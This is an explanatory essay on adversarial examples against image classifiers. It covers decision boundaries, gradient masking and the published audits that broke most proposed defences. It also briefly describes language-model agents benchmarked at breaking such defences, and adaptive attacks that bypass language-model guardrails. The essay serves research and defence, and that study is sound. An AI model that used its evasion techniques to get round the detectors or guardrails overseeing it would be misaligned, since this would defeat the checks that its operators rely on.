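# Why defences against adversarial examples have made limited progress, and what is known about decision regions

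## Adversarial examples, corruptions and decision regions

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The most accurate classifiers are deep neural networks, which apply a long series of simple arithmetic steps to the pixel values. The numbers that control these steps, called weights, are learned from labelled pictures. These networks do very well on ordinary photographs, but they misclassify some pictures that people recognise easily.

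An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their co-authors described the effect in papers from 2013 and 2014. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the GoogLeNet network's label for a photograph by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record.

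A corruption is a change that lowers accuracy but that no attacker chose, such as noise, blur, fog or compression. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption, at five severities each, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They score corruption robustness as the average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the world. Adversarial robustness is the worst-case accuracy over small changes tailored to the particular classifier. A defence is any change to the training, the model or the processing of inputs that is intended to reduce errors of either kind.

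### Threat models and the two accuracies

Testing a defence requires a numerical definition of "small". This definition is part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats a stated threat model as a requirement for scientific work, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who has full access to the model and its defence. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this is because full access allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement.

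The most common limit on the attacker is that no pixel may change by more than some ε. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, ε is often 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. This limit is written $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where δ is the list of pixel changes and the norm is the size of the largest one. Another common rule limits the straight-line length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

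Both rules are crude substitutes for "a person would not change the label". Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can far exceed either limit, yet nobody would notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adopted the per-pixel limit as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research. The choice matters because a network trained to withstand one kind of perturbation may be no more robust to another.

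Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Suppose a network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test pictures correctly and an attack breaks 4,000 of those. Its robust accuracy is 55%. If a better attack breaks 500 more, robust accuracy falls to 50%, although the network has not changed. Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, which requires a correct label for every permitted change, including changes that no attack has found.

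### Regions, boundaries and margins

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers, or equivalently a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes on which much of this research relies, has exactly this format. A network with $c$ classes computes $c$ scores $f_1(x), \dots, f_c(x)$ for a point $x$ and returns the label with the highest score. The decision region of class $k$ is the set of all inputs that receive label $k$:

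$$R_k = \{x : f_k(x) > f_j(x) \text{ for every } j \neq k\}.$$

"All inputs" includes many points that look like television static, because the network labels every point in the space, not only those that resemble photographs.

The decision boundary is the set of points where the top score is tied. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

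$$\mathcal{D} = \{x : f_i(x) = f_j(x) = \max_k f_k(x) \text{ for some } i \neq j\}.$$

The tied scores must be the maximum because the label does not change at a point where "ship" and "frog" tie but "dog" scores higher than both. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, study the surface $f_i(x) - f_j(x) = 0$ for one pair of classes at a time, the correct class $i$ and a wrong class $j$. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, define the boundary without using scores. In their definition, a point lies on the boundary if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains two points with different labels. In a two-class problem with a smooth network, the boundary is almost always a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, which means 3,071 dimensions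 for CIFAR-10 images.

In these terms an adversarial example is a nearby point across the boundary. The distance from $x$ to the boundary is the margin,

$$d_2(x) = \min \{\|\delta\|_2 : x + \delta \in \mathcal{D}\},$$

and the shortest successful perturbation is a hair longer than that. (*Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes a point of the hair: adversarial examples lie close to the boundary, not on it.) If the attacker may use perturbations up to length ε, a correctly classified picture is safe exactly when its margin exceeds ε. It follows that a defence has to move the boundary away from the pictures. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, use this to separate true robustness from a false sense of it. Gradient masking, where a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker and leaves the boundary where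 it was, falls on the false side.

Decision regions have too many dimensions to view directly. Covering a square with a grid of 100 points per side takes 10,000 points, as Burfitt and colleagues point out, and in $n$ dimensions the same grid takes $100^n$. Researchers can plot a two-dimensional slice of the input space through a given image, but what the slice shows depends on the two directions chosen. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show slices in which the same kind of boundary looks strongly curved, nearly flat or far from the image. They add that mathematicians currently have no closed-form description of the regions for most networks used in practice.

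### How small changes add up

The simplest classifier already shows why a change too small to see can flip a label. Take two classes and a single score $s(x) = w^\top x + b$, positive for one class and negative for the other, so that the boundary is the flat surface where $s(x) = 0$. Let there be 3,072 inputs, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and let the attacker move each pixel by 8/255, or about 0.0314. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the score. All the contributions then point the same way:

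$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.96.$$

Now let coin flips choose the sign of each pixel's change. Most of the contributions cancel, and the typical size of what remains is

$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times 0.0314 \approx 0.017.$$

The ratio is $\sqrt{3{,}072}$, about 55, although every pixel has moved by the same amount in both cases. For a picture with a score of 0.5, the attacker needs to move each pixel by a little over 4/255 to reach the boundary. With random signs, each pixel would typically have to move by 0.9, nearly the whole way from black to white.

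The distance from a point to a flat boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the weight norm, $d_2(x) = |s(x)| / \|w\|_2$. Here the norm is $0.01 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 0.55$, so the picture with score 0.5 lies 0.90 from the boundary. For comparison, the cube of possible pictures has a diagonal of length 55.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general form. If the average weight has size $m$ and there are $n$ inputs, the attacker shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no pixel moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Noise with zero mean shifts the score by zero on average. They proposed that this linear effect is also the primary cause of adversarial examples in deep networks, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports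 that networks made of many linear pieces cross significantly more pieces along the attack direction than along a random one, and treats this as a refutation of the proposal. That seems too strong, because the number of pieces crossed does not determine how far the score departs from a straight line. If the slope changes little from one piece to the next, the score can stay close to a straight line across many pieces.

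For a network with several classes, the gap between the leading score and a rival's takes the place of $s$, and the gradient of that gap (the list of its rates of change, one per pixel) takes the place of $w$:

$$\frac{|f_j(x) - f_k(x)|}{\|\nabla f_j(x) - \nabla f_k(x)\|_2}.$$

This estimate is exact only where the scores are linear. The DeepFool attack computes it for every rival class, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the label changes. Mickisch and colleagues estimate the margin by the length of the resulting perturbation. Like any distance obtained from a successful attack, this length can overestimate the margin but never underestimate it.

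The linear case also links adversarial examples to corruptions. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) consider a linear model that misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of a picture, made by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel value. The nearest error then lies at distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ from the original picture, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy in 3,072 dimensions lies 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far. They measured real networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, found that most test pictures fell near the linear prediction, and concluded that explaining adversarial examples does not require strange properties of the boundary.

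If that is right, the shape of the boundary is less mysterious than it seems. But the link covers only Gaussian noise, and fog or lower contrast moves an image in quite different directions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) supports the claim that greater robustness to adversarial perturbations does not imply greater robustness to common corruptions in general.

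### Attacks and families of defence

To attack a real network, a white-box attacker computes the gradient of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, with respect to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the picture back within the permitted limits if it has left them. Both methods use information about the network only at the points they visit, so the attacker doesn't need to know the shape of any decision region.

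Adversarial training answers such attacks by training on adversarial examples generated afresh against the current model. Mądry and colleagues put it as a problem with two nested parts,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where θ stands for the weights, $y$ for the correct label and $S$ for the set of changes that the threat model permits. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so projected gradient descent stands in for it. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues put the cost at up to fifty times that of standard training.

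Other families of defences leave the training objective unchanged. Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before the picture reaches the classifier, for instance by compressing the picture or having a generative model redraw it. Detection tries to recognise manipulated inputs and set them aside. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) used an asymmetry they found in the decision boundary's curvature, the way it bends at a point, to help tell clean pictures from slightly perturbed ones. Randomisation makes random changes to the input or the model at test time, so that the attacker cannot predict exactly which computation will be applied to the picture.

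Certified methods aim to prove that the label stays the same everywhere within a stated distance of a picture. Some do this by analysing the network's arithmetic, which takes a lot of computation. Others use randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of the picture and picks the label the network gives most often.

### The claim and its four premises

In a 2022 workshop paper, *Understanding Adversarial Examples Through Deep Neural Network’s Classification Boundary and Uncertainty Regions*, Shu, Xi and Kamhoua offer one explanation for why these methods have not solved the problem. They observe that statisticians know the shape of the boundary for many older models, such as support vector machines, but not for deep networks. They argue that we therefore do not know where the regions containing adversarial examples lie, and that without that knowledge "building a robust DNN model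 will remain an elusive task" (DNN is short for deep neural network). As a sign of the confusion, they cite two incompatible accounts from the early literature. One places adversarial examples in dense pockets created by the network's non-linearity, while the other, from Goodfellow and colleagues, has them filling broad continuous stretches because the network is too linear.

Shu and colleagues conclude from their experiments that a network's decision boundary surrounds each picture, leaving small cracks nearby, instead of following the border between classes. They trained ten copies of a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing only the random starting point. They then attacked one copy many times, starting from the same picture of a 1, recorded the range of values each altered pixel took, and sampled 1,000 new pictures from the box defined by the widest ranges. For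 a box of 375 pixels built from fast gradient sign attacks, the attacked copy misclassified 91.5% of the samples and the other nine misclassified none. For a box of 35 pixels built from a different attack, all ten copies misclassified between 48% and 97% of the samples.

The evidence is thin for such a general conclusion. It comes from low-resolution pictures, and the tables cover only a few of them. Shu and colleagues also found every box with existing attacks, a limitation they acknowledge. They conjecture that the cracks have lower dimension than the space and so have zero probability. This cannot be right for standard networks, because their scores vary continuously. If a wrong class has the highest score at one point, it also has the highest score throughout some small ball around that point, and a ball has volume. The boxes have few dimensions because the construction holds the remaining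 pixels fixed. The argument about ignorance does not depend on the conjecture, and others have made it more directly. Mickisch and colleagues call the limited progress of defences "partly due to the lack of understanding of the decision boundary" and of decision regions.

Taken apart, the claim has four premises:

1. Defences have made little progress.
2. Researchers understand decision regions poorly.
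3. The poor understanding helps to cause the little progress.
4. Better knowledge of decision regions would give better defences.

Someone can accept that defences have made limited progress and that decision regions are poorly understood, yet deny that either fact has much to do with the other. Adversarial training is an awkward case for the claim that poor understanding of the regions holds defences back. Mądry and colleagues took it from robust optimisation, and their objective assumes nothing about the shape of any region, yet Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues ranked it in 2020 among the most effective defences available. If the obstacle is too little training data, or a mathematical limit that applies to every classifier, then a perfect description of the boundary would barely change accuracy under attack.

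The last premise could hold without the causal one, since new knowledge might help even if its absence was never the main obstacle. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues believe that a better understanding of the ideal geometry of a robust model is key to building one. They point to defences that flatten the boundary directly and come close to adversarial training with less computation.

A complete map of a network's decision regions is out of reach, and it would be an unreasonable standard for understanding them, because it would already include every error the network can make. An attacker needs to find only one boundary crossing within the permitted distance, while a defender has to rule out all such crossings around images the network has never seen. The defender therefore needs general facts about where the boundaries are and what in training puts them there.

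## Re-testing published defences

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so the figure in a paper that proposes a defence depends on how hard its authors tried to break it. Since 2017, other researchers have attacked published defences again, mostly with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Three of these studies covered 32 defences in total. The researchers broke 30 of them, completely or in part, and the two that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

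### Ten detectors

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten schemes for detecting adversarial examples, from the first seven papers to propose such schemes. A detector only has to flag a manipulated picture, which looked easier than labelling it correctly. The paper considered an attacker who did not know there was a detector, one who knew the method but had no access to the trained detector, and one who knew everything about the detector.

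Even against the first attacker, six of the ten did much worse than originally thought, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector, which read the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the examples made with simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also flagged 28% of clean pictures.

The fully informed attacker beat all ten detectors. By Carlini and Wagner's count, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. The most effective one ran the network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and rejected any picture whose predictions varied too much. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but they were still too small to see.

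Carlini and Wagner merged the classifier and detector into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial", then searched for a picture that this function assigns to a wrong ordinary class. The exact form of the function mattered a great deal. In their first attempt on the randomised detector, it still caught 60% of the attacks. They worked out why the search was failing, changed the quantity it optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. Had they stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported a fairly good defence.

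The audit also undermined some beliefs about where adversarial examples lie. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had found that adversarial digits differ from real ones along directions in which real digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the blank border of MNIST pictures, which attacks tend to fill with faint grey, and found no such difference on CIFAR-10. Another detector relied on the assumption that adversarial examples produce atypical activations in the network's last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial picture scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time by that detector's measure. Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

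### How a gradient can vanish while the boundary stays put

Gradient masking caused many of the later failures. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). An image with a single pixel is enough to show how it works.

Let the pixel value $x$ run from 0 to 1, and let the network compute the score $s(x) = 10(0.5 - x)$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one means "dog", so the boundary is at $x = 0.5$. A clean cat picture at $x = 0.40$ is 0.10 from the boundary, and the attacker may change $x$ by up to 0.12.

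The network converts the score into a probability of "cat", $p = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$, and the loss is $-\log p$. At $x = 0.40$ the score is 1 and $p$ is 0.73, so the slope of the loss, $10(1 - p)$, is about 2.7. Since the slope is positive, the attacker increases $x$ by the full 0.12 and reaches 0.52, where the label is "dog".

Suppose a defender multiplies the score by 1,000. At $x = 0.40$ the score becomes 1,000, and $1 - p$ shrinks to about $10^{-434}$. Standard computer arithmetic cannot represent so small a number, so the computer stores $p$ as exactly 1 and the slope as exactly 0. The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of the slope, which is now zero, so it leaves the picture unchanged. Projected gradient descent starting from the same picture also fails to move it, however many steps it takes, and the evaluation counts the picture as safe.

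But the new score, $10{,}000(0.5 - x)$, is still zero at $x = 0.5$, so the boundary has not moved. The margin is still 0.10, and the network still labels the picture at 0.52 a dog. An attacker who knows about the multiplication can divide it out. One who doesn't can try nearby values and see how the network labels them, or train a substitute network that has a usable gradient and use its adversarial examples against the original. Trying values is trivial with one pixel but takes a cleverer search with 3,072, which is why masking can look convincing.

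*Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a thought experiment in which a network is changed to output only its top label instead of probabilities. This removes the gradient, but the network still misclassifies every picture it misclassified before.

Defensive distillation, an early and well-known defence, trains a second network on the probabilities produced by a first. It made gradient attacks fail, but *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested it with an attack that needs only the final label. Distillation had barely moved the decision boundary away from the images. On MNIST, the measured perturbation size was 0.0036 for the ordinary network and 0.0042 for the distilled one. On CIFAR, it more than doubled but stayed very small, rising from 0.0000056 to 0.000013.

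Masking can also arise by accident, and it can be hard to tell from real protection. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* reports that a network trained on adversarial examples with a perturbation size of 0.15 still misclassified up to 71.25% of the adversarial examples transferred from a substitute model. The same kind of attack was no longer effective against a network trained with a perturbation size of 0.3.

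### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested all nine papers accepted at the 2018 ICLR conference (a leading machine-learning meeting) that argued for white-box robustness without a mathematical certificate. One of the nine proposed a detection method not intended as a defence. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the design itself makes the gradient useless. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

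They distinguish three forms and give attackers a way around each. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no usable derivative or causes numerical problems like those in the one-pixel example. The attacker runs the picture forward through the real defence but replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Many such steps only clean up the picture, so their output is close to their input, and the attacker can often compute the gradient as if they left the picture unchanged.

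Stochastic gradients come from random choices at test time, which make any single gradient unreliable. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random draws. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from defences that loop through a network many times, so that the derivative of the whole chain becomes extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can rewrite the search in terms of other variables to avoid differentiating through the loop, or use the smooth approximation again.

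The falls in accuracy were large:

| Defence | Data | Robust accuracy reported by its authors | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each pixel becomes a row of ones and zeros) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations such as rebuilding the picture from clean patches | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (a generative model cleans the picture) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

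Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack over many random choices, which the developers of random resizing had dismissed as "computationally impossible". The defence they only partly broke was Defense-GAN, which uses a generative model to redraw handwritten digits. Their attack on it succeeded 45% of the time.

Two defences survived. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when perturbations were limited to 0.031 (about 8/255). The other was a variant by another group, which survived partly because the accuracy claimed for it was so low, about 16% at half that limit. Combining a masking defence with adversarial training could even reduce robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the audit reduced this to 30%, below what adversarial training achieves alone, because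 the combined network had trained against a weak attack and had not learned to withstand a better one.

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones. More steps should only help, so the iterative attack is probably stuck.
- Attacks without access to the network do better than attacks with full access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some pictures.
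- Random sampling within the limit finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger limit does not raise the attacker's success rate.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign of masked gradients in its developers' own results. Accuracy was 80% under an attack with full access to the network, but fell to 67% on adversarial examples made for another network. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses the same comparison as a test, on the principle that attacks using gradients should always outperform a gradient-free method unless the gradients are masked.

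### Thirteen defences whose authors had tried adaptive attacks

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The researchers chose thirteen defences from recent leading conferences, aiming for a variety of ideas, and circumvented all of them, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended baseline. The teams behind twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

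One defence was designed to disrupt gradients. It kept only the largest values in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero, so a minute change to the picture altered which values were kept. The network's scores jumped even when the picture changed by less than 0.1%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture to smooth out these jumps. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% without adversarial training and from 50.0% to 0.16% with it. Another defence included a line of code that computed $\log(\exp(y))$. This equals $y$, so it cannot move any boundary, but it made the gradients numerically unstable, and removing it broke the defence.

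A more worrying case was a defence that used a set of adversarially trained detectors, one per class. Its authors "seemed to have done everything right", and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand attack. But the original adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors of all the wrong classes at once, when fooling the one for the predicted class would have been enough. A corrected attack reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of the other from 55% to 37%.

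Unlike the 2018 audit, this one needed no new attack techniques, and Tramèr and colleagues call the problem "methodological rather than technical". They also argue that no automatic tool can replace a hand-made attack, because for any fixed attack somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. Their example is AutoAttack, a then-new standard set of four attacks. It had been run on four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

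### A defence from 2024

The same thing happened four years later to a defence with unusually good evidence behind it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, observed that people see an object through a stream of shifting, partly blurred views, while a classifier gets one sharp picture. Their network instead receives the picture at four resolutions at once, each copy with added noise and small random shifts. They also noticed that when an attack makes the final layer see a dog as a car, the features in earlier layers stay mostly dog-like. So they combine predictions from several layers using a rule called CrossMax, which rescales the scores and then uses, for each class, a lower-ranked score instead of the highest, to prevent a single fooled layer from deciding the result.

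They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 and without adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%, which would have beaten the best published results by 5 and 9 points. They also showed that attacks on the network produced changes that people could recognise as the target class. Many robust networks have this property, so it seemed to be evidence against masking.

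Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and attacked it on 100 test pictures per dataset. Each row below the second adds one element to the attack:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
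| Search on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Average gradients over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

With 100 pictures, each figure is uncertain by several points, which is small next to a fall of 50 points. The step that removes CrossMax is the most informative. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had presented CrossMax's changing choice of which layer supplies the decisive score during an attack as an advantage. But this change also means a gradient computed at one point soon stops being useful to the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found adversarial examples on a copy of the defence that used averaging instead, and many of them also fooled the real defence, so it had been open to these errors all along.

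Two existing checks would have revealed the problem. The first is to plot the loss around a picture. The plot was full of spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the random choices fixed. The second is to replace the network's final layer with one that guarantees every picture has an adversarial example nearby, and then run the original attack. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so its failure to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists.

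Fort found a bug in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' attack that allowed changes up to ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack produced the figures above. Zhang and colleagues did not test the larger networks or the versions with adversarial training, because nobody had released them. The 78% and 51% figures have therefore not been directly refuted, but there is little reason to trust them because they rely on the same standard attacks. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported that ensembles of weak defences give no significantly greater protection than their individual parts.

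### Audits by language models

If breaking a defence now mostly means applying known techniques with care, software might be able to do it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) measured how well language-model agents, which write and run their own code, can break defences unaided. Their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of defences written as teaching exercises but only 37% of those in researchers' own code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the researchers' defences. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many of the exercises, 75%, but only 13% of the researchers' defences.

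The benchmark has 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. Carlini and colleagues found the real ones by starting with 612,495 papers, narrowing these to 211 that proposed clearly different defences with public code, and getting the defences from only 46 of those to run. An agent receives the code and 1,000 pictures and must return altered versions, keeping the changes within a stated limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

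The exercises are real defences from the literature, rewritten in code that is easy to analyse, so the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of working with research code. In an earlier round of tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences to accept a picture and return scores in the required form. It computed gradients for 22, made a one-step attack work on 13 and an iterative attack on 11, so 29 of its 40 failures came before any attack had begun. None of the models broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. Masking accounts for some of the later failures, where the agent had a gradient but did not notice that its direction was not useful.

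The 37% figure therefore does not show that the other 63% of defences are sound. It is also old for this field. The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents have since become far better at the kind of software work that the tested agents failed at, so current models would probably score much higher.

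### What bad testing explains

The audits establish that the original evaluations were wrong, but they do not explain why ordinary networks have adversarial examples. A successful attack shows that an error exists within the perturbation limit without showing what in training caused it. The audits also do not give a failure rate for the whole field. Athalye and colleagues examined every paper of one kind from one conference, so selective choice cannot explain their result, but Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs for variety. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that more than thirty published defences, out of hundreds, have been shown to be ineffective.

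The audits also support a rival to the explanation that ignorance of decision regions holds defences back. The record may be weak because authors test badly and have little reason to test well. Most of the papers in the 2017 audit followed none of Carlini and Wagner's basic recommendations, and seven of the ten detectors came without code. An author who finds a strong attack on their own defence loses a paper. Outsiders gain little by looking for one because, as Carlini and colleagues note, academics do not usually count breaking a single defence as a research contribution. The argument about incentives is plausible, but none of the audits measured them. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern of failures in twelve language-model defences, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites their work as showing that adaptive attacks can bypass most existing guardrails.

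Bad testing explains why the literature overstated progress, but it does much less to explain why there was so little real progress. If every author had run the auditors' attacks before publishing, the defences would have been just as weak, and there would have been fewer papers. Bad testing may still have slowed progress considerably, because researchers who believe a false robustness figure of 80% spend time building on the wrong idea.

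In the one-pixel example, a defender who knew that the boundary was still at 0.5 would have ignored the vanished gradient, so one could blame the mistake on ignorance of the regions. But the defender needed only a decent estimate of the distance from the test pictures to the boundary. The auditors got such estimates without any theory of what the regions look like, using tools that were available to everyone by 2020. A poor estimate offers no protection, however. One of the thirteen defences used the number of attack steps as a stand-in for distance to the boundary, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.

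In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) attributed the difficulty of defending models partly to a lack of good theoretical tools for describing the solutions to the attacker's search problem. Without such tools, they argued, it is very hard to show that a defence rules out any of those solutions. Designers guessed instead, and several guesses were wrong. PixelDefend was based on the idea that adversarial examples lie mainly where real pictures are improbable, and Defense-GAN rests on nearly the same intuition. Athalye and colleagues then found adversarial examples among the pictures that Defense-GAN's generator can produce, so even a perfect version of its clean-up step would have left them unchanged.

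Better knowledge of the decision regions would have exposed that mistake before anyone built the defence. No attack can show whether it would also have led to a defence that works.

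## Benchmark results for perturbations and corruptions

Adversarial training held up in the audits, and later versions of it are much more accurate under attack. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel rose from 44% in 2018 to 74% in 2024. These figures are comparable because they come from the same test. Since 2020, most evaluations have used AutoAttack, and many researchers submit their models to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under attack.

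### How AutoAttack works

Projected gradient descent needs a manually chosen step size, and a poor choice can make a weak defence look strong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD, a version that adjusts the step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range, and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far.

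They also offered a new loss to deal with rescaled scores, which hid the gradient in the one-pixel example. It is a ratio of score differences:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x)}{f_{(1)}(x) - f_{(3)}(x)},$$

where $y$ is the correct label and $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Suppose "cat" is correct and the scores are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for frog. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.5, so this trick no longer hides the gradient.

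The new loss lowered robust accuracy more than the new steps did. Across 43 defended models, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 54.0% with the usual loss and 48.5% with the new one. Under the strongest fixed-step attack, it was 54.8% with the usual loss and 50.5% with the new one.

AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD with each loss, then FAB, which searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and finally Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times per picture. Each attack runs only on the pictures the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not present it as the strongest possible attack.

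For one network on the leaderboard, the AutoAttack figure is almost exact. Its designers trained it so that they could prove some of its labels safe, and the proof covers 32.24% of the test pictures. Under AutoAttack, the network still classifies 32.64% correctly, so its true robust accuracy is between the two. But it classifies only 44.73% of clean pictures correctly. For the most accurate models, proofs usually give a lower bound far below the attack result, so the attack result is the best available estimate.

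### What the leaderboard admits

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) accepts a model only if its gradients are generally not zero, it makes no random choices at test time, and it does not run an optimisation loop while classifying an image. It sets these rules because uncertified defences that break them often make gradient attacks harder without improving robustness much. The rules exclude defences such as Defense-GAN and the randomised network of Fort and Lakshminarayanan. The paper concedes that this may bias the leaderboard. A good defence of an excluded kind would not appear on it, so the top score is the best among models that a standard attack can test fairly well.

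AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defence admitted to the benchmark keeps only the largest values in each layer, the same idea that Tramèr and colleagues broke by averaging gradients. Its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.40%. Croce and colleagues then added a warning to AutoAttack that appears whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, because such a drop is a sign of gradient masking.

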